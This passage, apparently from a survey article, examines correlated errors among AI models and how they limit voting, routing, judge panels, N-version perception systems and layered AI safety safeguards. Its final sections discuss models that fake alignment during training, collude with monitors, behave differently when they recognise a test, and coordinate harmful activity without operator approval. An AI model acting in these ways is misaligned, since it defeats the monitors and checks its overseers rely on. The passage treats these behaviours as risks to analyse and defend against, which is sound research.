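Training data and copying are even harder to tell apart as causes of shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, and suggested that this was because developers had used similar sets of examples. Such examples often include text written by other models, so copying could produce the same result. Comparing only models from different developers does not solve this, because one company can train its model on another's outputs.

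The design of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali changed the order of the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Using the same random seed or the same worked examples for a whole test also produced patterns unrelated to what the models knew.

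To separate the effects of data, architecture and copying, researchers would have to train several models from scratch, changing only one of these at a time and keeping the models about equally accurate. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

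## Voting, cross-checking and layered safeguards built from AI models

Because AI models share many errors, a group of them is less reliable than its size suggests. How much less reliable depends on how the system combines them. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. A vote returns the most common answer. A cascade sends the question to a cheaper model first, then to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. All of these schemes return an answer that one of the models produced, so they are wrong whenever every model is wrong.

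### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turned this into a limit that developers can estimate before they build anything. The all-wrong rate is the share of questions on which every model in the group is wrong. For any scheme that returns one member's answer,

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate.

A perfect selector would reach this ceiling by picking a right answer whenever at least one model had it. Compared with always using the best single model, it would gain

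largest possible gain = P(best model is wrong) − all-wrong rate.

If the best model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and all the models are wrong on the same 2 per cent, no router or vote can improve on the best model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. This limit does not apply to methods that produce a new answer, such as averaging several numerical estimates.

In the software theory, the all-wrong rate is the failure probability of a 1-out-of-N system, such as reactor protection, where any channel can safely act alone. A system that answers questions has no equivalent safe action, so it must pick one of the answers, and it often picks a wrong one.

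Developers often judge a group of models by the average correlation between pairs. Chen proves that for three or more models this correlation does not determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Suppose three models each answer 10 of 100 questions wrongly, and each pair is wrong together on two questions. All three could be wrong together on as many as two questions or on none. Eckhardt and Lee had earlier made a similar objection to models of software failure that used a single correlation.

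| | All three models fail on the same two questions | Each pair fails together on a different two |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all three get wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Best possible score for a selector | 98 | 100 |
| Questions that a majority gets wrong | 2 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.11 in both groups, but voting gives worse results in the group with the higher ceiling, where the models are all wrong together less often. So neither the correlation nor the all-wrong rate predicts the result of a vote.

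### A common failure that came from the marking

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. In the June 2026 version of the study, Chen reported that all 67 failed 17 of 330 questions (5.2 per cent) from MATH-500, a mathematics test. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2 per cent, and Chen took the excess as evidence of blind spots common to the whole group.

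*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) explains in its September update that an audit then traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. For 16 questions, the grading program compared the models' answers with a reference such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which no response could match. In the other case, an answer had been cut short. The corrected count is zero out of 330. The best model's accuracy is 98.8 per cent, so a perfect selector would have gained only 1.2 percentage points on these questions.

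The true rate could still be above zero, since a rate of 0.9 per cent would produce no such question in a sample of 330 about one time in 20. But the other tests gave similar results. After the audit, there was no question in the harder mathematics, science or competitive programming tests that every model got wrong. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had one such question among 124, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

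Chen had also removed the answer options from a set of science questions and reported that all the models failed on 10 of 79. Most of those ten made no sense without their options. Of 54 questions that did make sense, each was answered correctly by at least one model. If an answer counts as right only when all five AI judges accept it, all the models failed on four of the 54.

A faulty oracle can therefore look exactly like a common failure, and can account for a growing share of the apparent common failures as the group gets larger. Suppose three models each err independently on 10 per cent of questions. All three will be wrong on one question in 1,000. If 1 per cent of the answer keys are also wrong, all three models will be marked wrong on 1.1 per cent of questions, and 91 per cent of those cases will be marking errors. With ten models, practically all such cases would be marking errors.

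Knight and Leveson could dismiss this risk because no input made all their programs fail. When all 67 models fail, someone has to read the question to find out why. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models failed the same 5 of 305 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that one of the five depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. The other two look like genuine shared errors, in which the right option was "both" or "none" and the models chose a more concrete one.

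Marking errors have distorted other tests. Stanford AI Lab describes 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Revising the test moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. OpenAI audited the programming test SWE-Bench Pro for similar flaws after the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

Chen's ceiling follows from simple arithmetic, so the audit does not affect it. The audit shows that the ceiling is close to 100 per cent on these tests, so the difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each question. When Chen gave a language model a summary of 15 models' strengths and asked it to choose one for each question, it chose the same model every time.

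### When a vote loses to its best member

For 98.4 per cent of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so that is the highest score possible when choosing among their answers. The best model scored 90.5 per cent, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3 per cent. The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and at least one model had the right answer on 43 of them.

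Correlated errors explain most of this shortfall. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75 per cent, and if they had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98 per cent of the questions. In a small group, however, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model even when errors are independent. Suppose three models err independently on 5, 20 and 20 per cent of questions. At least two are wrong on 5.6 per cent, so the vote is slightly worse than the best model alone, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote it when it is right.

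In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) measured how often a vote among three models beats the best of the three. The tests covered general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and questions that require combining facts from several documents (MuSiQue).

| Test | Groups of three | Groups whose vote beat their best member | Average change from voting |
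|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | 404 (9.95%) | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | 72 (4.68%) | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | 7 (0.61%) | −7.1 points |

In each of these groups, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. A method that always picked a correct answer when any member gave one would therefore have beaten the best member in every group, but voting rarely did.

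The arithmetic of a three-way vote shows what a group needs. Let D be the average share of questions on which a pair of members is wrong together, and F the share on which all three are wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts each all-wrong question three times instead of once, so

error rate of the vote = 3D − 2F.

Voting can give a group of models a lower error rate than its best member has alone if the models are accurate, fail on different questions, or both.

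Kim found that a popular diversity score is little help in identifying such groups. The score is the share of questions that at least one of a pair of models gets wrong, so two weak models score highly because they make many mistakes. Across the groups on the three tests, the rank correlation between this score and the members' average error rate was 0.97 to 0.99. Choosing the most "diverse" models by this score would therefore mostly mean choosing the least accurate ones. The rate at which pairs fail together was more informative. Among groups of similar accuracy, voting tended to work better when this rate was low, but the relationship was weak on MuSiQue, and part of it follows directly from the formula.

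### How many votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when observations are correlated. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for n independent judges. The panel is therefore worth

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

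Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.44 count as about two effective votes (9 ÷ 4.52). As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

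Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven families. On three language tests the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, which gives 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44. The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best judge and with an estimate for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. For the language tests, the estimate also allows for how hard people found each item.

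| Test | Best judge | Vote of nine | Estimate for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 on MNLI and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.9. Kohli also tried weighting judges by accuracy, and a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes, but these closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent judges. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21 per cent on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

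Comparing the panel with its best judge is a harsh test, because Kohli used the answer key to identify that judge. A user would not normally have the key, and different judges came first on different tests. On MNLI the average judge was right on 67.5 per cent of items, so the vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Voting therefore gives some protection against picking a poor judge, much as a second program protects against an unusually bad first one.

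"Effective votes" also measures how precise an average is, and it does not determine how often a majority is right. In the earlier example with 100 questions, both groups of three models have 2.5 effective votes, but one group makes three times as many voting errors as the other.

### Using disagreement as a warning

A panel can be more useful for flagging doubtful items than for deciding them. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37 per cent of items. Accepting only unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to a person would let through 29 errors, compared with 280 under majority voting, but the person would have to decide 681 items.

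Independent judges of this accuracy would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but their answers differed, so comparing them would have revealed a problem.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second model contributes when two models check the same claims. The share of the more accurate model's errors that the second model exposes by disagreeing is

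1 − false agreement ÷ error rate of the more accurate model.

Suppose one model accepts 5 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 10 per cent. If they err independently, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time, and the second model catches 90 per cent of the first model's errors. If the second model also makes every error the first one makes, it catches none of them, even though neither model's error rate has changed.

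Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find false claims that both models had accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the shared error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This fell to about 65 per cent on new kinds of claims. The detector worked as well with data from one model as with data from both.

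### Choosing models for their differences

Choosing the right models can improve a vote. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five from 38 models, using their compression-based measure of how models' writing differs, and selected the 200 most diverse. They compared these with other groups of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks, counting an answer only if at least three of the five models gave it.

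| Result per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Other groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. This is good evidence that diversity itself can help, because the groups were about equally accurate. The improvement disappeared under a stricter rule that required four of the five members to agree. The diverse groups then answered fewer questions and were right no more often when they did answer.

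### Cameras, detectors and road signs

Engineers have also applied N-version programming to machine learning in vehicles. The versions may be different models that process the same image, or copies of one model that process images from different cameras. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator, using five detection models and five cameras that each took 2,000 images.

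Their coverage measure is the highest score that any way of combining the versions could reach. Only objects that every version misses and false detections that every version makes lower it. They then combined the detections with a consensus rule, which keeps an object if at least half the versions report it. They scored the result by mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The two measures are on different scales, so only their trends are comparable.

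| Versions | Coverage, different models | Consensus score, different models | Coverage, different cameras | Consensus score, different cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.580 | 0.845 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.609 | 0.886 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.559 | 0.903 | 0.374 |

In this series, coverage rose with every added model, but the combined score peaked at 0.609 with four models, only slightly above the best single model's 0.588. The score probably fell with the fifth model because it was the weakest, and because agreement by at least half of the models then required three models instead of two.

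Extra cameras made the results worse. They were mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of the central camera, but Nagao and Machida scored them on the objects visible from the centre. An object seen from the side could appear in a different position or be partly hidden, so the result is weak evidence about systems that correct for the cameras' positions. All five were ordinary colour cameras, so the experiment did not test functional diversity, which would need a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar.

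Different designs covered more errors than similar ones. Two models from the YOLO family had a coverage of 0.84 to 0.85, while the best pair of unrelated models, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.93. But high coverage did not ensure a good combined score. When the system kept every object that either model reported, FCOS and SSD together scored 0.551, less than the 0.570 of FCOS alone. Keeping every report reduces missed objects but also keeps each model's false detections, which might make a car brake unnecessarily.

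Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, studied voting methods that take account of confidence and danger. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the models give to each sign. Suppose two models each give 0.55 to "speed limit 70" and 0.45 to "speed limit 20", while a third gives 0.05 to "70" and 0.95 to "20". A majority vote would choose 70, but soft voting would choose 20, because its total is 1.85 against 1.15 for 70. This works only if high-confidence predictions are usually right.

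Gao and colleagues also gave more weight to models that made fewer dangerous mistakes. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could cause a crash, whereas a driver still gets a warning if a model confuses a school crossing with a cycle crossing. They report that their weighted soft vote improved accuracy and reduced severe misreadings. An ordinary majority vote treats all wrong answers alike, as does most of the software theory.

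*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends diversity as a way to depend less on any single machine-learning component, but warns against assuming independence. It advises developers to base their estimates of correlation on experiments where possible, and to weigh the benefits of diversity against the extra complexity and the new openings it gives an attacker.

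### Layers of imperfect safeguards

The same reasoning appears in proposals for making advanced AI safe. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training several models with different architectures, data or starting values and combining their outputs by majority vote. It describes the models in such ensembles as making independent errors, but the measurements of language models contradict this.

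A broader proposal is defence in depth, which stacks several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI lists it among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind has adopted it against misuse. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that no known technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own. They add that if ten safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A single technique ten times as reliable as each of them would still fail one time in a hundred.

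Dung and Mai reply that the safeguards may share causes of failure. If all ten always fail together, the probability of harm is still 0.1. Even if they only occasionally fail together, harm can be far more likely than if they failed independently. Suppose each layer still has a 0.1 chance of failure overall, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that disables them all. The probability of harm is then at least 0.01, so the ten layers are no better than the single more reliable technique. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not reduce the probability below 0.01.

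Layers also add false alarms. If each of ten filters wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, and they do so independently, together they block almost 10 per cent. Nuclear plant operators accept the unnecessary shutdowns that layered safeguards cause, but a company that sells an AI service may decide to loosen its filters.

To look for shared weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that might defeat them:

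- developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals;
- models collude with one another;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

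| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the outputs by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
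| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined work | 2 |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five failure conditions, so using all three provides less protection than their number suggests. Dung and Mai find debate and representation engineering more complementary, because the only condition that might defeat both is that good behaviour fails to carry over.

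They call their analysis exploratory, and their own text casts doubt on some of its entries. For example, their table indicates that deception and collusion would not defeat iterated amplification, but the text mentions both as possible problems. The table also shows which conditions could defeat a technique, but not how likely those conditions are or how often the technique would fail under them. That omission matters because, in the software experiments, some programs with the same mistake rarely failed together, while others with unrelated mistakes often did.

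Several of these techniques also change the same model, one after another, so they resemble repeated rounds of testing on one program more than separate versions. If the model learns to hide its goals during one round, it may also hide them during the next. A separate monitor that can block the model's output is closer to a second channel, though it may share the model's errors if developers trained it on similar data.

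### Inputs chosen by an adversary, and models that coordinate

The software theory assumes that demands arrive at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the system's faults. An attacker breaks this assumption. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful message in 1,000, and both miss the same message only once in a million. The pair is very reliable against random messages, but an attacker who finds one message that passes both filters can send it repeatedly. Protection against an attacker therefore depends on how hard such a message is to find, which the demand profile from ordinary use does not show.

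Diversity can still make the attacker's search harder, because one input must defeat several models. Gao and colleagues tested their road-sign system on images altered by two standard methods, which make small changes to the pixels that increase a model's error. The accuracy of single models fell sharply, while the three-model system held up better, especially with weighted soft voting. However, these methods usually target one model at a time, so the result does not show how the system would fare against an attacker who knows how the vote works and searches for changes that mislead all three models.

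Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that versions do not influence one another, but AI agents may exchange messages, read one another's work or recognise that another model is checking them. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Dung and Mai treat collusion as a possible weakness of debate, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, all of which use one model to check or train another.

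Collusion would also undermine the measurements in this field. A correlation measured on test questions describes mistakes that models make while trying to answer correctly, so it does not predict whether a monitor would deliberately let another model's harmful action pass. Even a long run without failures would be weak evidence if the models could recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

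Preventing the models from communicating removes one way for them to coordinate, but near-identical models may still act alike. A simple conventional program avoids that problem because it was not trained on the same data and has no goals to conceal. It could serve as the "possibly perfect" channel that Littlewood and Rushby describe, for example by enforcing a fixed limit on payments. But many of the harms that AI monitors are meant to catch, such as deception, are much harder to reduce to a fixed rule.
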